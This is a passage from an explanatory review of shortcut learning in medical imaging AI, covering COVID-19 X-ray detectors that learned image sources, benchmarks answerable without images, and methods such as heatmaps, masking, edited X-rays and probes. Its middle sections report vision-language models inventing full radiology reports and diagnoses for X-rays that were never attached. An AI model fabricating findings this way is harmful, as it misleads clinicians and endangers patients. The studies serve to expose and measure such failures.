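The paper's p-values, both far below 0.001, are not valid. They come from McNemar's test, which compares two sets of predictions on the same images, but the paper used it to compare one network's predictions on two different sets of images. The drops from 1.00 to 0.38 and from 0.96 to 0.63 are better evidence, and they are too large to be due to chance in which images were tested.

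As a possible remedy, the researchers continued training the first network on 80 COVID-19 images from Spain and 80 pneumonia images from CheXpert, after which it did much better on those two sources. They suggest that the extra training helped the network ignore clues about the source. But each class again came from a single source, so the network could have learned to tell the Spanish images from the CheXpert ones. Heatmaps did not show which had happened, and the researchers acknowledge they have not shown that the adapted network uses medically relevant features.

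### Cropping to the lungs

If markers and the edges of an image reveal its source, keeping only the lungs seems an obvious solution. Work by Maguolo and Nanni, which Roberts and colleagues cite, shows how much information the rest of the image contains. With the lungs removed, a network could still identify which collection an X-ray came from, with AUROCs of 0.921 to 0.9997, and could predict COVID-19 with an AUROC of 0.68.

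Ben Ahmed and colleagues' networks failed on X-rays from unfamiliar sources despite cropping, but a rectangular crop around the lungs still includes the heart, the spine and parts of the ribs. Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues removed more of the image in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* (2021). They trained one network to outline the lungs, blanked out everything else and trained three common networks to classify the result as COVID-19, other pneumonia or normal.

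With only the lungs visible in the images, the best F1 score for COVID-19 was 0.83. It fell to 0.74, with an AUROC of 0.90, when the COVID-19 images for training and testing came from different databases. The AUROC suggests that some of what the network learned carried over to a new source. But Teixeira and colleagues also tested how well an image's source could be identified from the lungs alone, and concluded that a strong source bias remained even after everything outside the lungs was removed.

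The outlining was probably not the main weakness. The outlines had a Dice score of 0.982 against the reference outlines. The Dice score measures overlap as twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. But a high score is easier to reach for large organs than it sounds. On CT scans, Maleki and colleagues got an average Dice score of 0.92 for the lungs with a crude rule that marked all the air in the body, including the windpipe and gas in the bowel.

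Even with a perfect outline, the shape of the lungs can reveal the source of an X-ray, because it differs between children and adults. The brightness and texture inside the outline can also reveal it, because they depend on the machine and its software. Dack and Dai's network, described earlier, identified the source almost perfectly from the lungs, heart and nearby vessels.

Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, measured how much the X-ray machine affects a network's performance. They trained a network on 300 X-rays from one model of Fujifilm machine at a hospital in Santander, Spain, and tested it on four sets of 94 images. Half the images in every set showed COVID-19 and half showed healthy lungs, so the network could not infer the diagnosis from the machine.

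The table shows how much lower the AUROC was on images from a second hospital than on new images from the first. The response function is a machine's rule for converting the X-rays that reach its detector into brightness.

| Machine at the second hospital | Response function | Fall in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Same Fujifilm model | Same type | 0.098 |
| Carestream | Same type | 0.189 |
| General Electric | Different type | 0.335 |

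The last drop reduced the network to guessing. Cropping can't remove the effect of a response function, because it changes every pixel, including those inside the lungs. The drops also include the effect of changing hospitals. The drop on the Carestream images was only about 0.09 larger than the drop for the same Fujifilm model.

Adding General Electric images to the training set also lowered the network's AUROC on Fujifilm images from the first hospital by 0.080, and its heatmaps began to highlight areas outside the lungs. The researchers attribute this to the mix of machines. But they kept the total at 300 images, so the new network had only 202 Fujifilm images to learn from, about half of them from the first hospital, which may be part of the reason.

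Their results separate two problems that the COVID-19 detectors usually had together. Taking both classes from the same machines prevents a network from using the machine as a shortcut, but it does not prepare the network for a machine that produces a different kind of image.

### A detector that kept its performance

At least one COVID-19 detector passed a reasonably sound external test. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task Using Chest X-ray* (2022) evaluated a model on four clinical datasets totaling 15,097 patients. The training images with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals and the same months of 2020, and laboratory tests determined the labels. The model performed about as well on outside datasets as on images from the hospitals that supplied its training images.

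This is much better evidence than a high score on a mixture of public collections. It shows that the failures of the early detectors were not inevitable and that how researchers collect the images can matter more than how they design the network. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a later paper on preparing X-ray collections, names shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack of usable COVID-19 models and warns that adding more data does not necessarily help.

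A detector that passes an external test may still not be useful in a hospital. The usual reference label for COVID-19 is the result of a PCR test, which looks for the virus's genetic material. Roberts and colleagues point out that a detector scored against PCR cannot be shown to outperform it, because every disagreement counts as the detector's error. A detector could have been most useful where PCR tests were scarce or took days, or alongside a doctor's other evidence, but an accuracy score alone does not measure either benefit.

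It is unclear how many of the flawed detectors were used on patients. DeGrave told Diagnostic Imaging that hospitals had probably not used the models his team tested, largely because doctors relied on PCR. According to the university's own account (Allen School, 2021), several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, a well-known detector, but it was unclear whether they used it in patient care.

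## Vision-language models that answer without the X-ray

The COVID-19 detectors could get the right label from parts of an image unrelated to the lungs. A vision-language model also receives a question, and the wording of the question can provide a similar shortcut. If most of the pneumonia questions in a test have the answer "yes", a model can score well on them by always answering "yes". Researchers can check for this by removing the image, or replacing it with another, and measuring how much the answers change.

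### Descriptions of images that do not exist

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to the most capable models at the time without attaching the images. One question asked the model to interpret a chest X-ray, and GPT-5 replied with a full radiology report describing clear lungs and a heart of normal size.

The researchers call such an answer a mirage. The mirage rate is the share of answers that GPT-5 judged to neither mention the missing image nor express uncertainty. The questions covered 20 subjects, from medicine to art, and the models had average mirage rates above 60%. When the researchers told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in evaluations, most rates rose to between 90% and 100%.

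They also asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to describe and diagnose a missing chest X-ray. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model diagnosed a disease more often. The prompt stated that one image was attached, so the experiment partly measured whether the model would accept a false statement. But medical software could easily make the same false statement after a failed upload, and the doctor would receive an invented diagnosis without a warning.

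### How much accuracy remains without the image

Asadi and colleagues define a model's mirage score on a benchmark as

accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%.

For example, on MicroVQA, a benchmark of questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 44% correctly without the images and 61.5% with them, so its mirage score was 71%. The average across four models and six benchmarks was 70% to 80%.

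The mirage score does not correct for guessing. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that was 70% accurate with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 71%, even if the text contained no clues.

The paper also states that every model gained more accuracy from the text than from the images, but its counts for Gemini 3 Pro contradict this. That model answered 32% of the MicroVQA questions correctly without images and 69% with them, so the images added 37 percentage points. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert-level medical questions, it scored 38% without images and 78% with them. Among the three models with published counts, Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate with images and the least accurate without them, so it seems to have depended least on the text.

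When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. Benchmark makers often use this kind of guessing to find questions that don't need the image, and the result suggests that this method misses some. Asadi and colleagues think that a model picks up more clues from the text when it assumes an image is present, but they did not examine what happens inside the model.

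### A text-only model on chest X-ray questions

The most extreme result in the paper comes from *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a chest X-ray benchmark with about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 studies from four US health systems. GPT-4o turned each radiologist's report into bullet points and then into questions with four options, without using the image. Almost three quarters of the questions are about which findings are present or absent.

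Questions written this way can sometimes be answered without the X-ray. Suppose someone has to choose which of these is absent: a heart of normal size, clear lungs, intact ribs or a collapsed lung. Most people would choose the collapsed lung without looking at an X-ray. The checks that Pal and colleagues describe tested whether a question required radiological knowledge and interpretation, but not whether answering it required the image.

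Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the ReXVQA training questions with the images removed. On the benchmark's private test set, the model outperformed every frontier model and exceeded radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

This experiment is a text version of the file-only test on the Kermany collection. It shows that the questions contain strong clues, but not that the other models used them. The text-only model had been trained on 100,000 questions in the same style, an advantage that the radiologists and probably most of the other models lacked.

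The human scores published with ReXVQA come from three radiology residents who answered questions on 200 cases. Pal and colleagues reported that MedGemma was 83.8% accurate and the best resident 77.3%, a difference of about 13 questions, and called this a significant milestone. Since a model can do so well on this benchmark without any images, MedGemma's lead is weak evidence that it reads X-rays better than a resident.

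### B-Clean and what it costs

To repair existing benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean:

1. Every model in the comparison answers all the questions without the images.
2. The researchers delete each question that at least one model got right.
3. As an optional step, they train a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the deleted ones, and also delete whatever it can answer.
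4. All the models answer the remaining questions with the images.

They applied B-Clean, without the optional step, to three benchmarks, none of them specific to chest X-rays. MMMU-Pro covers 30 academic subjects. The table shows the number of questions and each model's accuracy before and after cleaning.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
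| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

B-Clean deleted 74% to 77% of the questions, probably including many good ones. If the text contained no clues and three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions, and B-Clean would delete those questions.

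The remaining questions are also unusually hard, because every model got them wrong without the image. If a model's answer is influenced by what it would guess from the text alone, that influence will mostly be misleading. This may be why GPT-5.1 did no better on the cleaned MicroVQA than random guessing among five options.

Asadi and colleagues therefore advise using the cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning. Adding another model requires repeating the cleaning. They also point out that the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, but the new leads were about five and ten questions, which could be chance. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three.

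### Changing the X-ray and keeping the question

Swapping the image avoids some of these problems. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked 2,548 yes-or-no questions in three groups:

- 452 questions were about a finding that a radiologist had marked on the X-ray, so the correct answer was always "yes".
- 1,400 questions used other MIMIC-CXR images, with 650 "yes" and 750 "no" answers.
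- 696 questions asked whether a sentence from a report described the X-ray. Most of the sentences contained a deliberate error.

The researchers tested five vision-language models and three controls. Two of the controls were language models that received only the question. The third, RAD-DINO, received only the image and used a separate simple classifier for each finding.

They then replaced each X-ray with one from another patient, once with the same label for the finding in question and once with the opposite label. A model that uses the image well should change its answer mainly when the label changes. The last two columns of the table show how many originally correct answers each system changed.

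| System | Input | Accuracy, all questions | Balanced accuracy, image needed | Changed, same label | Changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | Both | 68.8% | 0.634 | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | Both | 65.0% | 0.610 | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | Both | 58.2% | 0.574 | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | Both | 47.9% | 0.500 | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | Both | 46.6% | 0.489 | 13.6% | 15.0% |
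| MedGemma 27B | Question | 55.3% | 0.530 | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | Question | 40.7% | 0.433 | 0% | 0% |
| RAD-DINO | Image | 72.2% | 0.660 | 17.7% | 59.5% |

RAD-DINO could not answer the questions about report sentences, so its scores cover fewer questions.

MedGemma 27B outperformed two of the models that had the X-ray, even though it received only the question. It answered "yes" to 93% of the questions about findings, so its accuracy was 91.8% on the group where "yes" was always correct but only 46.4% on the 1,400 questions with mixed answers. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" every time, even with the X-rays. Mistral Small 4 changed its answers about equally often under both swaps, so the new image affected its answers, but they didn't follow the label.

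The other three vision-language models used the image, yet they kept about half of their correct answers when the label was reversed. They may have relied on the question, but RAD-DINO, which never received it, also kept about 40% of its correct answers. Ordinary misreadings and errors in MIMIC-CXR's software-generated labels probably explain much of this.

The image mattered more for pneumonia than for most findings. The three models and RAD-DINO changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers for pneumonia and consolidation when the label was reversed. For atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), three of the four changed less than 6%.

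Lotfinia and colleagues also placed a black rectangle over the area the radiologist had marked. In the pneumonia cases, this changed 53% of MedGemma 1.5's correct answers, 46% of Gemma 4's, 35% of Qwen3-VL's and 17% of RAD-DINO's. But a model can use the image and still give wrong answers. Of the 97 marked pneumonia cases, MedGemma 1.5 identified 64, Qwen3-VL identified 55 and Mistral Small 4 identified none.

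Whether a model invents findings when it has no X-ray depends on the model and the prompt. Without an image, Gemma 4 declined to answer any question about a finding. When given a photograph of a cat, it replied 1,562 times that it could not answer because there was no chest.

Two radiologists also read a balanced set of 200 cases. They were 86% and 82% accurate, compared with 50% to 73% for the eight systems. The radiologists had sharper images, at 512 × 512 pixels instead of 224 × 224, which may account for part of the gap.

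The finding was present in all 80 cases of a second set. Three radiologists scored 59% to 81%, and LLaVA-Med scored 100% by answering "yes" every time. A model that ignores the image can therefore outscore radiologists on a test without negative cases.

### No collapsed lungs found in 432 cases

An average over several findings can hide a complete failure on one of them. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) tested five open models on 6,048 questions about ChestX-ray14 images. For each of seven findings, they used 432 images with the finding and 432 without it.

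They left out pneumonia because there were too few cases among the oldest men. The closest of the seven findings is infiltration, a hazy area that can be a sign of pneumonia. The table shows how many cases of infiltration and pneumothorax each model detected, except for MedVLM-R1, which answered "no" to almost every question.

| Model | Accuracy, all findings | Infiltration detected | Pneumothorax detected |
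|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 69.8% | 60% | 38% |
| Lingshu 7B | 62.0% | 59% | 67% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B | 53.4% | 64% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 51.8% | 40% | 0% |

HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL missed all 432 collapsed lungs. Their explanations were fluent and specific, and often described the signs of a collapsed lung before stating that they were absent. Qwen2.5-VL also found none with three other prompts, but HuatuoGPT-Vision found 6% when it had to answer in one word. On a second dataset, in which radiologists had outlined each collapsed lung, both models again found none of 432, including the 144 largest.

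These two models illustrate the paper's title poorly, because their overall accuracies were already close to the 50% expected from guessing. MedGemma illustrates it better, because it had the highest average but missed 62% of the collapsed lungs and wrongly reported atelectasis in about 68% of the X-rays without it.

Kale and Bajwa then trained a simple classifier on each model's last-layer activations just before it answered. On the second dataset, this classifier could partly separate collapsed lungs from the other X-rays, with AUROCs of 0.72 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.75 for HuatuoGPT-Vision. The last layer therefore contained some of the relevant information, although less than in the two better models, which had AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.89. Part of the problem was the model's threshold for answering "yes", as with the classifiers on the official test split.

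### Whether the benchmark or the model is at fault

If a benchmark can be answered from text, one could blame the benchmark rather than the models, and for ReXVQA this is largely right. A model that can guess well without the X-ray may still use it when it has one, and Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images.

Benchmarks for written reports and lists of findings have similar weaknesses. *RadMatch* (2026) compared ten models with a fixed template report that required no image, and named only three that beat the template on MIMIC-CXR. In *Reliability Stress Tests and Decision-Time Routing for Chest X-ray Vision-Language Models* (2026), cautious models scored high on exactly matching the correct findings because they tended to answer "Normal".

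But flawed questions cannot explain why LLaVA-Med gave the same answer for every X-ray, or why two models missed every collapsed lung in a test where half the cases were positive. Inventing an image is also a fault in the model, regardless of how anyone scores the answer.

Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025), in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, tested models on questions where the expected answer was wrong. They collected 100 images of unusual anatomy, such as a heart pointing to the right, and matched them with 100 images of ordinary anatomy. All the models received the images. On average, 25 models scored 71% accuracy on ordinary anatomy and 28% on unusual anatomy.

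GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80% on ordinary anatomy to 44% on unusual anatomy, and in 49% of the unusual cases it gave the answer that would have been right for ordinary anatomy. The accuracy of three medical students fell only from 91% to 83%, so the unusual images were not much harder to read. Warning the models that the anatomy might be rare usually helped, but only by 4 to 14 percentage points.

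These results show that a model's expectations can override the image even when the question requires looking at it. They cover models from 2025 and seven types of image, so they do not show how often this happens with pneumonia on chest X-rays.

### The strongest models of late 2026

Newer models have replaced those in the *Mirage* study, but nobody seems to have published chest X-ray results for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 or anything newer, with or without the image.

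There is some evidence that Gemini 3.0 Pro, one of the models in *Mirage*, can read medical images well. According to CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, it did better than trainees on 50 difficult radiology cases, whereas every major model tested in September 2025 had done worse. The lab keeps the cases private, so the model is unlikely to have learned the answers from the internet. The related Gemini 3 Preview also roughly matched radiologists on pneumonia in the small CheXpert test described earlier.

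In October 2026, Lynch tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on photographs of 200 biopsied skin lesions (*A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, 2026). Each model chose the right diagnosis from six options for 42% of the lesions. A convolutional network from 2015, fine-tuned for about 20 minutes on public skin images, was right for 62%. The network had the advantage of training for this specific task, which the general models may have lacked.

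Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven frontier systems on 32 real patient cases and found that the models stopped reading an image at the first finding. A model that does this could miss pneumonia when an X-ray also shows something more obvious, but the cases were not specific to chest X-rays.

Researchers could run the image swaps on the newest models without access to their internal workings. Lotfinia and colleagues estimate that their full set of swaps and covered images requires a few thousand extra answers per system.

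## Finding and removing shortcuts

Replacing an X-ray with another patient's shows whether a model uses the image, but not which part it uses. Researchers have several ways to identify that part, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Technique | What it can show | Must researchers already suspect a shortcut? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing patients with and without a feature | Performance depends on the feature or on something that accompanies it | Yes |
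| Heatmaps | Which areas influenced an answer | No |
| Masking | The visible part of the image predicts the label | No |
| Edited X-rays | Changing one feature changes the answer | Yes |
| Probes | What information a layer of the network contains | Usually |

A file-only check, like the one on the Kermany collection, shows only that the data contain a shortcut.

### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

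The best-measured shortcut in chest X-rays is for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), not pneumonia. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. It is easy to see on an X-ray, so a network can find many collapsed lungs by detecting the drain. But those patients are already being treated, and undiagnosed cases are more dangerous.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues found the problem by examining the errors of a network trained, like CheXNet, on ChestX-ray14. A radiologist noticed that many of the collapsed lungs the network missed had no drain, and then recorded which test cases had one. The AUROC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

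The paper reports that 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test had a drain. If those with and without a drain were compared with the same negative images, the three AUROCs are consistent with a share closer to 60%. The discrepancy does not affect the difference in AUROC between the two groups.

The researchers also tried an automatic search that didn't require them to suspect drains beforehand. They sorted the collapsed-lung images into clusters by the network's internal features and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. Somebody still had to look at the clusters to see what distinguished them. The same method also failed to separate the known subgroups in a collection of arm X-rays.

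Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the comparison with networks trained on CheXpert. Each test had 300 images with a collapsed lung and 300 without, and none of the negative images showed a drain. The table gives AUROCs for the largest training set.

| Collapsed lungs in the test | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 (external) |
|---|---|---|
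| All with drains | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Half with drains | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| None with drains | 0.77 | 0.66 |

The gap was about twice as large on the external images. Hospitals everywhere use chest drains, so this shortcut can raise a model's score on an ordinary external test and go undetected.

A gap between the groups could have other causes, such as differences in the size of the collapse. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides more evidence that drains matter. It examined a known difference in model performance between men and women, which was significant with the natural mix of drains (p < 0.001) but not with a test set balanced by drain (p > 0.1).

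Pneumonia has no equally clean test because its main treatments are drugs, which leave no object on the X-ray. Portable scanners, image processing and the hospital's style of framing can all serve as shortcuts, but they affect the whole image and are hard to separate from how ill the patient is. Age is also a real risk factor for pneumonia. Researchers can compare groups only if somebody has recorded the relevant feature. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) stresses this limitation for subtle differences in how hospitals take images.

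### Do heatmaps reveal mistakes?

Grad-CAM, a common way to make heatmaps, uses the grid of features in one of a network's last layers. It weights each feature by its effect on the score for a disease, adds up the results at each position and highlights the positions with the highest totals. The grid is often coarse. In one recent network it had 10 × 10 positions for an image of 320 × 320 pixels, so each position covered a square of 32 × 32 pixels.

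That network appears in the largest test of whether heatmaps can warn of errors at a new hospital. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on ChestX-ray14, then tested both on other NIH images and on images from Stanford and Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions, checking each X-ray for up to 12 findings, including pneumonia.

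The researchers measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest. They divided the share of the heatmap that fell on the chest by the share of the image the chest occupied. If 75% of the heatmap fell on a chest that filled half the image, the value would be 1.5. They then checked whether correct alarms had higher values than false ones.

The table shows the convolutional network's results. The AUROC here is the chance that a correct alarm gets a higher value than a false one. Confidence is the distance between the network's score and its threshold.

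| Hospital | Share of alarms that were false | AUROC, heatmap | AUROC, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 64% | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 47% | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 57% | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The heatmap was useless at two hospitals and less informative than confidence at the third. For the vision transformer, the heatmap's AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.54 at all three hospitals. Chapagai and colleagues also built an error detector that combined the heatmap with measures of confidence. Including the heatmap barely changed the detector's AUROC, and the confidence intervals ruled out a gain above 0.011 for either model at any hospital.

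For the convolutional network in Hanoi, the heatmap made the detector worse. On the NIH images used to set up the detector, errors were slightly more common when the heatmap was centred on the chest, so the detector counted this as a sign of error. In Hanoi, errors were less common with such heatmaps. Much of this reversal probably came from differences in which findings the network flagged at each hospital.

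There is also a mathematical reason not to treat such a heatmap as a second opinion. In this type of convolutional network, the values on the full map, before Grad-CAM removes the negative ones, have an average of

z − b,

where z is the network's raw score for the disease and b is a constant. The map shows how the evidence behind the score is spread over the image. A false alarm can come from strong but misleading evidence in the chest, and its heatmap will then look as sensible as that of a correct alarm.

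The study tested only one property of heatmaps, and a heatmap that highlights a chest drain would pass because the drain lies in the chest. A radiologist might notice that the drain is highlighted, but the study did not test how radiologists would use the heatmaps.

Experiments with clinicians give little reason for optimism. In a randomised study led by Jabbour, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with pneumonia as one of three possible diagnoses. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of them saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a standard model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while deliberately biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points.

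The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations did not undo the harm from the biased model, even though some showed it relying on irrelevant features such as low bone density. Heatmaps can therefore help researchers spot a possible shortcut, but they do not reliably protect an individual patient.

### Hiding the lungs

A simpler test is to mask the lungs and check whether a network can still predict the disease. If it can, the rest of the image must contain some information about the label.

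In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) used 93,203 X-rays from PadChest. They trained networks on five versions of the images: the full X-ray, one with the lungs blacked out along their outline, one with a rectangle around the lungs blacked out, and the reverse of each mask, which left only the lungs or only the rectangle. Each network did well on images masked the same way as those it had trained on. The lowest AUROC for pneumonia was 0.74, from the network trained on images with the rectangle blacked out, which removed most of the chest.

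A radiology resident with five years of experience identified only two of 35 cases of disease in X-rays with the lungs masked out, and one of those was an enlarged heart that the mask had left visible. So the networks were probably using information that a radiologist would not use for the diagnosis.

The researchers then tested the networks on full X-rays from ChestX-ray14. For pneumonia, the network trained on full images had an AUROC of 0.62, and the one trained without the rectangle had 0.52, close to guessing. This fits the idea that the clues outside the lungs were specific to the Spanish hospital. But the second network was trained only on images without lungs, and the difference between those and full X-rays could also have lowered its score.

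A mask can itself provide clues because the black area keeps the outline of the lungs, so Sourget and colleagues also used rectangles. A precise outline may also remove real signs of disease at the edge of the lung. For fluid around the lungs, the network trained on full images had an AUROC of 0.47 when tested on the lungs alone, but 0.91 when tested on the rectangle around them. The low score is therefore not good evidence that the network made no use of signs of the disease.

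Masking requires an outline of the lungs but no hypothesis about what the shortcut is. It cannot detect a shortcut inside the lungs, such as the texture a particular scanner produces, and it does not fix the shortcuts it finds. Training only on the lungs does not adequately fix them either, as the COVID-19 detectors showed. In this study, the pneumonia network trained that way scored 0.55 on the external images, lower than the one trained on full X-rays.

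### Adding a disease to a real X-ray

Researchers can test for shortcuts more directly by changing one feature of an X-ray and checking whether the model's answer changes. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool that makes such edits from a written prompt, such as "middle lobe pneumonia". The tool adds random noise to a real X-ray, then removes it step by step while steering the image towards the prompt. The edited image keeps much of the patient's own anatomy.

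Two readers, a radiologist and a radiology resident, examined 800 edited images. They judged 93% to be realistic and found pneumonia in 89% of those meant to show it. They saw no unedited X-rays for comparison, so the 93% figure may be too high. The edits were also less precise than the prompts. For most other conditions, the heart looked enlarged in 35% to 50% of the images edited to show them.

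Cooke and colleagues added six findings, one at a time, to X-rays without disease and ran four existing models on the edited images. Adding one finding tended to raise the predicted probability of the others. Ark+ was the least affected overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for every finding by 20 to 58 percentiles. They conclude that the models use signs of one disease as a shortcut to predicting another. That is likely, but some of the rise may be legitimate, because an edit can unintentionally add a second finding.

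To remedy this, they trained a new network on 65,315 real X-rays from ChestX-ray14 and 136,000 artificial ones. The table compares its AUROC for pneumonia with that of a public network trained only on real ChestX-ray14 images.

| Test images | Real images only | With edited images |
|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| PadChest | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| CheXpert | 0.54 | 0.57 |

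Most of the gain for pneumonia disappeared outside the training hospital. The image generator had learned from MIMIC-CXR, so PadChest and CheXpert are the true external tests. The improvement on them was only 0.02 to 0.03, and even this may not come from the edited images, since the public network was trained differently. Ark+, which had trained on several other collections but not on PadChest, scored 0.88 on PadChest. More varied real images may therefore help much more than edited ones, though Ark+ also differs in design.

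The researchers do not need to know which findings a model uses as shortcuts, but they can test only those that the tool can draw. The retrained network did better when they checked it with the same tool that had produced its training images, but it might have learned patterns specific to that tool's images. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) avoids this problem by using one generator for training and another for the audit. Training on edited images made networks less reliant on the direction of the X-ray without making them worse at detecting fluid around the lungs. The training and test images both came from ChestX-ray14, so it is unclear whether the benefit would carry over to another hospital.

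### Looking inside MedCLIP

Probes are simple classifiers that researchers attach to the layers of a trained network to see what information can be read from each layer. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (August 2026), Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues attached 17 probes to the image part of MedCLIP, a model trained to match medical images with text. They trained each probe to detect a disease and measured how far its outputs were from 0.5, the undecided value.

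On 25,596 test images from ChestX-ray14, the final probe had an AUROC for collapsed lung of 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for images without. This gap of 0.028 does not seem comparable with the earlier gap of 0.17, because Pedersen and colleagues also split the negative images by drain, so each AUROC apparently compares images with the same drain status. A drain cannot help to rank images that all have one, so a probe that relies heavily on drains could still show a small gap.

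The probes' confidence in detecting collapsed lungs rose sharply in the last few blocks of the network. The researchers interpret this as a sign of a shortcut, because earlier experiments had found that small, local shortcuts appear in late layers. But confidence also rose there for collapsed lungs without drains, so the network may have detected the disease itself. Training probes to detect the drain would show at which layer information about it becomes available, but not whether the diagnosis depends on it.

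The data were also weak. A program had assigned the drain labels for the negative images, and it had missed a drain in three of the five images that the researchers inspected. Only 82 of the 21,770 PadChest images in a second test showed a collapsed lung.

### Removing age and sex

Some shortcuts are easy to identify because they rely on traits that hospitals record, such as a patient's sex. Jabbour and colleagues showed in 2020 that networks could identify sex from X-rays with AUROCs of 0.96 to 1.00 in three collections. They then trained networks on data in which sex perfectly predicted pneumonia. On 1,000 test patients without this link between sex and pneumonia, these networks detected pneumonia with AUROCs of 0.53 for MIMIC-CXR and 0.63 for CheXpert, compared with 0.78 and 0.82 for networks trained on data without the link.

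To fix this, the researchers took a network trained to detect pneumonia and retrained only its last layer to detect heart failure. The pneumonia labels did not have the same bias as the heart-failure labels, so the features in the frozen layers might reflect the lungs more than the patient's age. When heart failure was perfectly linked to age in the training data, this method raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84.

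That result comes from 111 patients at the hospital that supplied the training data, so it is not an external test. The better network had also trained on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, while the weaker one had started from everyday photographs, so some of the gain may come from training on more X-rays. Researchers can use the method without knowing which feature is causing the bias, but they need a first task that they trust to be free of it.

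Later work has mostly tried to remove age and sex from the network's features, which requires those attributes to be on record. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Sun, Li and Sun, 2026) reports a 59% reduction in demographic structure with only a slight loss of AUROC on 34,809 CheXpert images. Other researchers have edited the images instead. In *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026), one version of the editing tool noticeably distorted the disease predictions, while another left them almost unchanged.

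If removing information about age and sex lowers a network's accuracy, the network may have lost either a shortcut or real signs of disease that resemble signs of age. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) separates these explanations by comparing patients of the same age. For fluid around the lungs, the removal lowered the AUROC overall but not among patients matched by age, so the network had been using age as a shortcut. For an enlarged heart, a loss of up to 0.008 remained after matching, which the paper attributes to a shortcut based on sex.

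*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) argues that removing the information can also create new bias. Its CheXpert experiment trains and tests on the same artificially skewed mix of men and women, so it does not show what would happen at a hospital with a different mix.

### Correcting the score for the drain

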